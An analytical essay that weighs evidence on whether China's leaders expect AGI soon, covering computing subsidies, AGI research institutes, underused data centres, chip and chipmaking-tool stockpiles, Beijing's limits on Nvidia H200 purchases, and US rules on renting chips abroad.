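Beijing's city government has a scheme that is closer to paying for calculations. It refunds 40% of what an AI company spends on Chinese computing and 30% of what it spends on foreign computing, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Companies therefore pay 60% of the Chinese price or 70% of the foreign one, so Chinese computing can be up to about 17% more expensive before foreign computing becomes the better deal. The higher refund favors self-reliance, but the city still covers 30% of spending on foreign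 computing, which suggests that it wants its AI companies to have plenty of computing whoever makes the chips. This could come from a belief in AGI or from an ordinary wish to attract start-ups, and many cities without famous laboratories have similar schemes.

The semiconductor "Big Fund" is the central government's largest such effort. Its $47 billion third round, which ChinaTalk's two debaters argued over, came in 2024. But the state launched the first round in 2014, when few politicians anywhere had heard of AGI, so it evidently had other reasons to want a chip industry.

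The size of the third round might still reflect a new belief, but we can't tell from its timing. US export controls and ChatGPT both arrived in late 2022, so a bigger fund in 2024 could be a response to either. Knowing what the money buys would help. Factories for the simpler chips in cars and washing machines would be no use for AGI, while those for advanced accelerators would be useful for AGI and every other kind of AI.

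Chip factories also take years to build and longer to work well. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 would get little from a fund that started investing in 2024, and would do better to buy as many foreign chips as possible, even illegally. The Big Fund is therefore some evidence against the view that China's leaders expect AGI very soon. It is equally consistent with leaders who expect AGI in the late 2030s and leaders who never think about it. But leaders who expect AGI soon and think that foreign supplies could stop at any moment would both buy foreign chips and build factories, so Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 are better evidence against a belief in AGI soon than the fund is.

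### Projects that say they are about AI or AGI

Research budgets with a narrower purpose might be better evidence of China's beliefs about AGI than its big infrastructure budgets. After the 2017 AI plan, the central government created an AI "megaproject", a name that Chinese officials use for their most important science programmes. ChinaTalk puts its budget at only $300 million and says that it ended up funding dozens of small research projects. If there were 50 of them, they would have received an average of $6 million each. Dividing the money this way makes sense for supporting a young field, but not for building one very expensive machine. However, the megaproject's organisers chose their priorities before ChatGPT, when American officials were not planning giant clusters either.

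The industry ministry's later funding round included the term "AGI", but ChinaTalk's sceptic dismisses its clusters of 1,024 GPUs as negligible compared with American ones. The comparison is slightly unfair, because DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 GPUs to train V3, the base model for R1. A thousand GPUs were enough for serious research, but a state that believed in scaling up models as fast as possible would have needed more.

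The same ministry requested clusters of 100,000 accelerators in its 2026 communications plan, so it applied the AGI label to the small clusters and classed the large ones as infrastructure. An analyst who searched Chinese budgets for "AGI" would have found the less important spending.

### The best case for an AGI motive

The most serious arguments that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI rely less on budgets than on institutions. Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the support of the city government and the national science and education ministries. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person. The Chinese term for AGI has two meanings, but that ambiguity doesn't support sceptics here, because Zhu and his colleagues clearly use the term in its more ambitious sense.

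CSET describes an even bigger effort in Wuhan, in central China. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and one of the city's development zones announced a platform for what they called "autonomously controllable AGI". This was 18 months before ChatGPT was released, so its popularity can't have prompted the announcement. In November 2022 Peking University helped set up a second institute in Wuhan, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its researchers are building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of simulated people. In January 2025 the state's main funding body for basic science included this kind of research in its guide to AGI funding.

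Researchers at both institutes think that AI will become general by acting in the world and learning from the results, not only from text. Wuhan's factories, hospitals and public services are therefore both customers and training grounds. CSET infers that putting AI into industry is itself a step towards AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argues similarly that, for China as a whole, ordinary applications bring in money and political support while frontier research gives the country general intelligence under its own control, so the state sees no need to choose between them.

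This is a serious objection to the table of motives, because it removes the difference between spreading AI and betting on AGI. If Chinese leaders think that using AI in steelworks leads to AGI, they might subsidize it for that reason. But leaders who only wanted better steelworks would subsidize it too. If both giant clusters and scattered applications count as signs of an AGI strategy, neither is much evidence of one.

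The Wuhan case also depends on whose beliefs the spending reflects. Quite possibly, the scientists were pursuing AGI while the officials who funded them wanted industrial growth and social control. Zhu says the simulator will be useful for managing very large cities and monitoring people's movements, which a Chinese mayor would want whether or not it led to AGI. The city's AI computing centre also had plenty of ordinary work. By September 2024 it was serving 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 products and services.

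The amounts of computing are small too. The centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 0.4 EFLOPS, in September 2024. China had over 5,000 times as much by June 2026. Even the 30 EFLOPS that planners expected for all of Wuhan in 2025 would have been about 4% of the national total in mid-2025. These comparisons are rough because the figures may assume different numerical precisions.

The Wuhan scientists could be committed to AGI even if the computing figure is low. BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks", and people who believe it would expect to need less computing than OpenAI does. But in that case the 4 trillion yuan can't be evidence of their influence. If the state were betting on Zhu's kind of AGI, it would be spending on robots, simulators, brain science and researchers' salaries, and the boom in data centres would have some other cause.

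*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests a more modest interpretation, that the central government has not settled on one approach to AI and is letting several develop. In the model, a government that paid for BIGAI and Wuhan for this reason could have a low p and a high V, like the gambler, but its researchers would need only a few buildings and computers.

The best recent evidence for something more is in Zhengzhou, in central China. Economic Information Daily's *企业深化产业布局 算力网有望拉动4万亿元投资* (2026) reports that a national computing centre has opened there with capacity on the scale of 100,000 accelerator cards. At his July briefing, Jiang said that 60,000 Chinese AI chips were already running at the site. JRJ's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿* (2026) reports that he also announced that the first cluster of 100,000 entirely Chinese chips was in use. He probably meant the Zhengzhou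 site. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic could still say that nobody in China was building on this scale, and ChinaTalk's editors wrote that a radical centralisation of resources would be a reason to reconsider.

This centralisation is not yet radical. The cluster's 100,000 chips are less than a tenth of what China added in 2024. The operators plan to share the machine among many users, including developers of large models, drug researchers, cybersecurity teams and engineers running industrial simulations. A state racing to build AGI would be more likely to give it all to one or two laboratories. The site is also a showcase for self-reliance, because it uses only Chinese chips.

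An analyst might think there is a 60% chance that leaders who expected AGI within ten years would have built such a cluster by now, and a 40% chance that other leaders would have. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her estimate that China's leaders expect AGI within ten years would rise from 20% to 27%. The industry ministry also wants more clusters of this size, but she should not raise her estimate by the same amount again for that, since the same policy probably explains both the cluster and the ministry's plans.

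## What do underused data centres show?

In early 2025 Zhengzhou, which now has a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, had so much spare computing that operators were reportedly giving away vouchers for it, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) reports that Chinese media had been complaining about idle AI data centres since late 2023. Idle capacity alone doesn't show whether a government expects AGI. A government that expected AGI to need enormous amounts of computing could build ahead of demand, but local officials who had no opinion about AGI and wanted growth before their next promotion would leave the same half-empty buildings.

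What an underused data centre shows depends on which parts of it are idle. Land, buildings and power lines stay useful for a long time, so a government preparing for future demand could sensibly build them early. AI chips lose value much faster, so the government would buy them as late as possible unless it expected to lose its supply. Empty rack space therefore fits deliberate preparation better than racks full of unused chips do, but the best-known figures combine the two.

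### Five figures, five measurements

| Reported | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Under 5% in use | Ordinary processors in privately held servers |
| March 2025 | Up to 80% idle | New computing capacity from the 2023–24 building boom |
| 2026 | 20–30% in use | Some data centres in western China |
| July 2026 | 71.4% occupied | Rack space in computing facilities nationwide |
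| October 2026 | 36.8% in use | AI computing capacity nationwide |

The lowest figure is the least relevant to AI because it covers central processing units, the general-purpose chips found in every computer, and not accelerators. Che's *China sees glut of AI data centres* took the figure from a report on cloud computing by the State Information Centre, a government research body.

MIT Technology Review (2025) took the 80% figure from Chinese publications, and it applied only to new capacity. By mid-2026, Chinese readers were sharing a JPMorgan report that mentioned an estimate of up to 80% for the country's data centres in general. The Chinese news site Guancha objected in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) that the broader estimate counts AI centres together with ordinary web hosting, cloud services and supercomputers.

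*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, gives 20% to 30% as the low end for western centres. Guancha attributes the same range to a Reuters source, so the two estimates may not be independent.

The 71.4% comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) gives the Chinese term, *shangjialü*, which means the share of rack space that has equipment in it. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translated this as the "overall utilization rate", which could easily make foreign readers think that most of China's chips were busy. In November, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), in the *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party school that trains senior officials, called 71.4% a clear improvement but gave no earlier figure.

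Three months after the ministry's announcement, *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026) put the actual use of AI computing at 36.8%, using data from the ministry, research institutes and industry. This figure and the ministry's could both be right. Guo reports that clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators generally have over 70% of their racks occupied, but their servers are only 25% to 40% busy.

Guancha distinguishes five measures that people call utilisation: the share of racks with equipment, the share of equipment switched on, the load on the chips, the share of training time that does useful work, and the share of capacity that earns money. In its example, a centre for about a thousand accelerators in a western city had less than half its racks occupied, and the servers in them were less than 30% used. A local official could have reported utilisation of nearly 50% and an engineer nearly 30%,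 while multiplying the two gives under 15%.

An analyst would therefore be wrong to infer a recovery from the figures of 20% for 2025 and 71.4% for 2026. Guo makes a similar mistake when comparing China's 36.8% with an estimated vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centres. Vacancy describes space, so the closer Chinese figure is the 28.6% of rack space that is empty.

Even a consistent series would be hard to interpret while capacity is growing so fast. If China's AI capacity grew steadily at 177% a year, about 40% of the June 2026 total was less than six months old. Operators need time to set up their machines and find customers, so some new capacity would be idle even if every centre eventually filled up. If 36.8% of the 2,185 EFLOPS was in use, that was about 804 EFLOPS, slightly more than China's entire AI capacity a year earlier.

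### Why local governments overbuilt

The central government launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme in 2022. It aimed to use data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, for work that could wait, and to keep work that needed an instant response near users in the east. The Strategist reports that solar power can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east. The government chose eight hubs, some of them in the east, and ten clusters of data centres within them.

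Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes the programme as a national vision made up of local projects. According to The Strategist, officials in poor inland provinces saw the projects as a chance to attract investment and improve their own political standing. They offered subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and help with housing. Shaanxi wasn't one of the chosen hubs, but built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks in the hope of becoming one. Guizhou, the programme's showcase, has not made a profit on its data centres.

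*以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026), an editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, blames distorted incentives more than technology. A data centre adds to a local government's tax revenue and GDP figures. The local state-owned companies that build data centres often assume they will earn steady rent, as they would from mature infrastructure. Guo compares their approach to property development, in which the builder finishes the rooms and waits for tenants. One of MIT Technology Review's sources was a real-estate contractor before he moved into AI data centres in 2023.

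Some builders hardly considered demand. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, warned in April 2024 that many places were building data centres to suit their suppliers' sales plans. The next month Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far north-east, agreed to a 14 billion yuan data-centre project that would use only Chinese suppliers. Jixi's leaders could take credit for the investment long before anyone knew whether the centre would have customers.

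### Idle chips in the middle of a shortage

Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) reports that one leading Chinese AI company has had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was running out of computing. Yet the same article repeats the 36.8% figure. A country can have far too much computing and far too little at the same time because one unit of it often can't replace another.

Distance between data centres and their customers is one reason capacity sits idle. In June the east had 55.9% of China's AI capacity but, by market estimates that Guo cites, 74% of the demand. The west had 32.6% of the capacity and 11% of the demand. If total demand equalled total capacity and no work could move between regions, the west would use only about a third of its capacity (11/32.6), about a quarter of the east's demand would go unmet, and 22% of national capacity would be idle. Some work can move,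 so distance probably explains less than that 22%, and Guo reports an idle share of 63%.

Much of the remaining underuse seems to come from the chips. Guo says that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are full and have sold their new capacity in advance, while most centres with lesser brands are idle. Some advanced cards still sell for 70% of their original price after their owners have written them off over five years. The *Study Times* says that many local state-owned companies bought low- and mid-grade chips that cannot keep up with large models. Moving a model to an unfamiliar chip also takes a lot of engineering work. Che reports that officials tacitly ordered many government-backed projects to favour Chinese hardware, so some of the idleness results from the pursuit of self-reliance.

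How well a data centre is managed can matter as much as its hardware. Economic Daily describes a centre whose staff did not understand the software that ran its chips. The centre's utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer sent engineers to work there, and then rose above 80%.

Many centres were also designed for training models, because in 2023 and 2024 their builders expected many companies to rent chips to train their own. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, demand moved towards inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Remote centres are poorly placed for inference. Guo says that data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai, while some new applications need a response within about 5 milliseconds.

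Most builders of these training data centres had no model of their own to train and hoped to rent out the chips. A thousand chips that nobody rents do little to prepare for AGI, so building a data centre for training rather than for chatbots is weaker evidence of AGI ambitions than it first appears.

A low national average can hide a shortage of advanced chips. If the best 30% of China's AI capacity were fully used and the other 70% were only 10% used, the national rate would be 37%, almost exactly Guo's figure, but people who needed the best capacity would still face a serious shortage. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds something like this in data on more than 1,000 facilities. It traces the high vacancy rates to an industry that grew up serving many small customers, and reports that AI data centres are filling remarkably quickly. It calls the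 belief that China is "empty" a lazy assumption. Leaders who expected AGI would care mainly about the advanced chips, so the national average is weak evidence of whether they have enough for a large training run.

### Xi's warnings and the boom in Ulanqab

Xi Jinping complained at a senior Party meeting in 2025 about provinces duplicating each other's projects. He mentioned AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" The Strategist reports that he also criticised officials who invest recklessly and leave their posts before the debts appear.

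He returned to the subject on 16 October 2026, while visiting data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Taiwan's Newtalk reported in *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026) that his greatest worry about China's leading new industries was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in together and finally scatters. He also warned against blind competition by places that ignored their own conditions.

Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses prioritizing ecological conservation, pursuing green development* (2026), left out the warning but included Xi's instruction to finish further computing projects on schedule. Xi meant both, and according to Guangming Daily's *推动算力产业加速发展* (2026), he also said that the industry was growing faster and had broad prospects. An analyst who read only one of these reports could conclude that Xi wanted to end the boom or that he wanted to encourage it.

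Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people, is an exception to the reports of empty western data centres. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) describes 22 computing projects under construction in one development zone there, with nearly 30,000 builders. Alibaba, Apple, Huawei and ByteDance have moved into the city. Like many western places, Ulanqab has cheap wind power and a cold climate, but its data can also reach Beijing in under 5 milliseconds.

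Electricity use is a useful check on such stories because busy servers draw more power than idle ones. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and officials expect it to use 9 billion in 2026, an average of about 1 gigawatt. This suggests that many of the machines are working.

Ulanqab could still overbuild. The state broadcaster CCTV says in *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026) that the city has signed more than 100 data-centre projects, and some may never find tenants. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) also raises doubts about whether such a dry region has enough water. But the private companies that have moved in expect to use or sell the computing, so Ulanqab's success is better evidence of commercial demand than of belief in AGI.

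### Does Beijing want less computing or better computing?

According to The Strategist, the central government responded to idle capacity by restating that every data centre should have a utilisation rate of at least 60%, and that cities whose existing centres operate below 50% should not get new large ones. How strict these rules are depends on how utilisation is measured. A centre at the national average for rack occupancy, 71.4%, would meet the 60% minimum, but one at Guo's average for the use of AI computing, 36.8%, would not, and a city full of such centres could build no more large ones.

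The *Study Times* article also calls for tighter approvals and strict limits on inefficient projects outside the national hubs. It warns that unused centres could leave local state-owned companies with long-term debts and even cause financial trouble. But it expects the industry to keep growing and supports the orderly development of large clusters. In the three months to the end of September 2026, China's AI capacity rose by 407 EFLOPS to 2,592, after a rise of 303 in the previous quarter. Beijing is trying to control who builds data centres and where, but there is no sign yet that it wants less total capacity.

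Idle data centres are very weak evidence of what China's leaders think of AGI, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Guo finds most of the idle capacity among local state-owned platforms, traditional data centres and small operators, while the three big state-owned telecoms companies, which Beijing controls more directly, make a profit overall. Provinces tend to copy whatever Beijing praises, so they would probably build even more carelessly if the leaders did expect AGI.

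Some evidence suggests that Beijing is deliberately building ahead of demand. In July the *People's Daily* published a commentary, *谋算力也应提效能* (2026), which defended "moderate redundancy" today as room for tomorrow's development. Its model was electricity, where China spent years building more supply than it immediately needed, and data centres are now using that supply. This is fairly good evidence that building ahead is respectable in Beijing, but planners evidently didn't need to believe in AGI to do the same with power stations.

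Beijing's remedies for underused data centres are slightly better evidence of its beliefs about AGI than the underuse itself. Leaders who thought AGI was near and decisive would probably want to gather good idle chips for the best laboratories, but the *Study Times* recommends renting out spare computing through "compute banks" and "compute supermarkets", and finding more uses for it in industry. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that China's leaders expect AGI within ten years. If she thinks that 70% of leaderships with that expectation would favour such remedies, and 90% of those without it, her probability would fall to about 16%.

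The large clusters are the hardest to explain by local ambition. Guo says they usually take six to eight years to pay for themselves and run a very high risk of losses in the first two or three. Their servers are at most 40% busy, yet the industry ministry wants more clusters of this size and some that are ten times larger. If the ministry cared only about today's customers, it would fill the existing clusters first. Its officials must expect demand to grow, or value the clusters for reasons other than profit. AGI could be one of those reasons, but so could support for Chinese chipmakers.

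## What do stockpiles of chips and chipmaking tools show?

Between 2023 and early 2025, Chinese companies repeatedly rushed to buy chips and chipmaking machines before the United States and its allies stopped selling them. Fear of a ban is enough to explain most of these purchases, though they can look like preparation for a race to AGI. From the summer of 2025, however, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying chips that the US government was willing to let them have.

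### The cost of holding stock and the cost of going without

Suppose a company will need one more accelerator next year. If it buys the chip now, it pays a year's interest and the chip loses some of its value before the company needs it, which together cost $3,000. If it waits and a ban arrives first, it goes without the chip and loses whatever the chip would have earned. Writing q for the probability of a ban and L for the lost earnings, the company should buy early if

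qL > $3,000.

A cloud company that would earn $15,000 from the chip should buy early if it thinks a ban is more than 20% likely. A laboratory that hopes to build AGI might value the same chip at $150,000, so it should buy early if the probability is above 2%. The press reported that most of the American controls were coming before they were imposed, so both buyers would probably have put the chance of a ban well above 20% and bought early. An analyst could identify the laboratory only if it bought when a ban seemed unlikely, or bought more chips than any ordinary business could use.

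An analyst might think that 95% of companies that expected AGI would stock up before a likely ban, and that 90% of other companies would too. The likelihood ratio is then under 1.06, so stocking up is very weak evidence that a company expects AGI. It is also evidence about the company's beliefs rather than the government's.

### Four rushes to buy

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the best ones. The Dutch government began to require export licences for more of these machines in September 2023, and the United States tightened its own rules in October. ASML's quarterly results show that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and was 49% in the first half of 2024. Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography imports in December 2023, roughly ten times as much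 as a year earlier.

Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said it was working through a backlog of Chinese orders, many from 2022 or earlier, and that most of the machines were for older types of chip. The buyers were chipmakers, but some, such as SMIC, are partly state-owned and have received money from the state's Big Fund. The state was more involved in this episode than in the other three.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor and supply it with data quickly. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The United States banned the sale of HBM to China that December. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had acquired 13 million stacks, enough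 for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators, which need eight each.

Huawei also acquired processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since 2020. In October 2024 investigators took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC processor inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part, although Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million such processors. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses two, so that would be enough for about a million accelerators. Nobody has shown publicly that the Chinese government ordered the purchases.

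If these estimates are right, Huawei had more memory than its TSMC processors needed. It presumably expected Chinese factories to supply more processors, so it was probably planning for years of production rather than one enormous training run. But the memory won't last long. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and 6 million Ascend accelerators in 2027. Even if Huawei had used none of its 13 million stacks by then, they would last about 16 months at the lower rate and three months at the higher one.

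The last rush was for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the American rules of 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia had recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter, so it had not filled many of the orders.

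All three named buyers were private companies. They had good reason to fear a ban, but they also had an ordinary reason to want the H20, because demand for inference had just risen after DeepSeek's success that January. The H20 suits inference better than training because it calculates slowly but has plenty of fast memory.

### Why did Beijing turn down Nvidia's chips?

The US government agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. At the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

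In December President Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200. A rule in force from 15 January 2026 let American officials consider applications to export it case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. But *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing deliberately restricted purchases. In May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and was unsure whether Beijing would let any in.

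Beijing partly relented in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, whereas a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Feng adds that the companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs.

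Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow at first. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

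Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips. The sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

Then on 17 November Kress, by now also interim chief executive, said that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, which could mean the actions of either Washington or Beijing. Whichever he meant, Nvidia had withdrawn, so an analyst shouldn't count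 China's lack of purchases after that date as another refusal by Beijing.

Beijing's earlier restrictions are harder to reconcile with a belief that AGI was near. A government that expected AGI within three years, and thought it would be decisive, should have acquired as many H200s as it could. The possibility that Washington would withdraw the offer was a reason to buy quickly, as the internet companies had done with the H20.

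Turning down the H200s was a real but limited sacrifice. The 200,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent could have bought would have provided roughly 200 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, about 9% of the AI capacity that China reported in June 2026 and about half of what it added in the next three months, although the official figures may be for a different precision. H200s are also better for training large models than most of the chips in that total, so the 9% figure probably understates the loss to the best laboratories.

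Security fears are one possible explanation. American politicians had proposed in 2025 that exported chips should report their location, and Chinese officials suspected that Nvidia's products contained a similar feature, which Nvidia denied. The US conditions for selling the H200 may have deepened these suspicions. In the January rule, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States and required applicants to list remote users in China.

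But the Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland, and told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. This would keep suspect hardware off mainland networks, but it would do little to protect the companies' models and data if the chips had a backdoor. Security concerns may explain why officials wanted Nvidia's chips out of government systems, but they don't explain the rest of the policy very well.

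Beijing might also have been bargaining. If it had bought H200s eagerly, Washington would have seen how badly China needed them and might have asked more for the Blackwell chips it was still withholding. But holding out for a better offer meant waiting, so if China's leaders were bargaining, they probably didn't think a few months' delay would make them lose a decisive race.

The third explanation, that officials were protecting Chinese chipmakers, fits the details best. It explains why Beijing preferred companies to use Nvidia's chips abroad rather than at home, and why buyers had to say what was wrong with the Chinese alternatives. Analysts whom Feng interviewed called the July policy a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage of chips for training while Chinese manufacturers improved their own. One lawyer told her that Chinese chips were unlikely to close the gap soon.

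Protecting an industry this way means giving up some computing now for a larger or safer supply later. Like investing through the Big Fund, this makes sense for leaders who expect AGI in the late 2030s or never, but not for leaders who think a rival will win everything in 2028.

An analyst should therefore adjust her estimates by different amounts for different AGI timelines. Suppose she gives a 6% probability that China's leaders expect AGI within three years. If she thinks leaders with that expectation would have had a 30% chance of restricting the H200, and other leaders a 60% chance, her probability falls by half, to about 3%. She might also give a 20% probability that they expect AGI within ten years. If she puts the corresponding chances at 55% and 60%, that probability falls only to about 19%.

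### Renting chips abroad

The restrictions also hurt Chinese companies less than they appeared to, because the companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. For example, The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Such chips don't count towards China's official capacity, so analysts who rely on that total will underestimate how much computing Chinese laboratories can use.

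Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes US guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were. But a Chinese company could still rent chips someone else owned. In November BIS (2026) announced a new rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements" in other countries.

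Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

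"Significant" turns out to be quite a small amount. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, added up over all the chips. An H200 performs just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

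DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, each with about the same score. A Chinese company that rented enough chips abroad to repeat that run would be well over the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between them might not keep the company under it.

Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If computing alone limited its releases, at least half of the computing it uses to develop models would be abroad. The true share could be lower, because reorganising its work around the remaining chips would also slow releases. The company may also have reason to exaggerate the harm, since doing so might persuade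 Beijing to give it more Chinese chips.

Another laboratory, Z.ai, had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The project was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek is also short of computing power. In November it reportedly limited non-paying users and cut off their longest conversations (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

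All this is good evidence that Chinese laboratories badly want more computing. A belief in AGI may be part of the reason at Moonshot. ChinaTalk quotes Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". But DeepSeek had to limit users because it had too few chips to serve them, which could happen to any company with a popular chatbot, whether or not it believes in AGI.

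The state let companies use Nvidia's chips abroad while limiting them at home. Leaders who expected AGI soon might have been content with that, since it gave their laboratories computing power abroad without giving Nvidia the Chinese market. This is the best argument against treating the H200 restrictions as proof that Beijing doesn't believe in AGI. However, the arrangement lasted only as long as Washington allowed it, and leaders in a hurry would probably have wanted as many chips as possible in China before Washington stopped allowing it.

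Beijing's response to the new rule may be better evidence of its beliefs about AGI than its earlier policy was, because Chinese laboratories can no longer count on the foreign alternative. If China's leaders let Moonshot's next model arrive six months late rather than reassign other users' chips to the company, they probably do not expect a decisive race to end soon.

### Tools for later and chips for now

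A buyer can use a chip as soon as it is plugged in, but a chipmaking machine yields no chips until a factory has installed it, learnt to use it and started production. Which of the two a buyer chooses should therefore be some evidence of when it expects to need computing. Suppose the same money buys either 100 accelerators now or the machines for a factory that starts production in three years and then makes 40 accelerators a year. If every accelerator lasts five years, the buyer has the following number of working accelerators:

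| Time since purchase | If the money bought chips | If the money bought tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100 | 0 |
| 4 years | 100 | 40 |
| 6 years | 0 | 120 |
| 10 years | 0 | 200 |

A state that expected a decisive race to end within two years would spend everything on chips. A state that expected the race to last ten years would prefer chipmaking tools, but so would one that expected no race and just wanted a chip industry.

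China seems to have bought chipmaking tools mostly for long-term expansion rather than stockpiling. According to Goujon and colleagues, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China, excluding lithography, grew very rapidly in 2023 and early 2024. Over the next seven quarters, those sales fell by only about 3% a year, while sales by the top five Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year. If the buyers had only been hoarding, sales should have slumped once they had enough, so Chinese factories were evidently still expanding.

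Much of that expansion had little to do with AI. China's share of world production of older, simpler chips rose from 32% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

Stockpiled tools also need upkeep, and foreign engineers still maintain much of the advanced equipment in Chinese factories. In 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allied countries to stop servicing this equipment and selling spare parts for it. Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines would then deteriorate and eventually fail. A government preparing for a complete break with the West could rely on its foreign machines only for a limited time, which helps to explain why Beijing wants Chinese ones.

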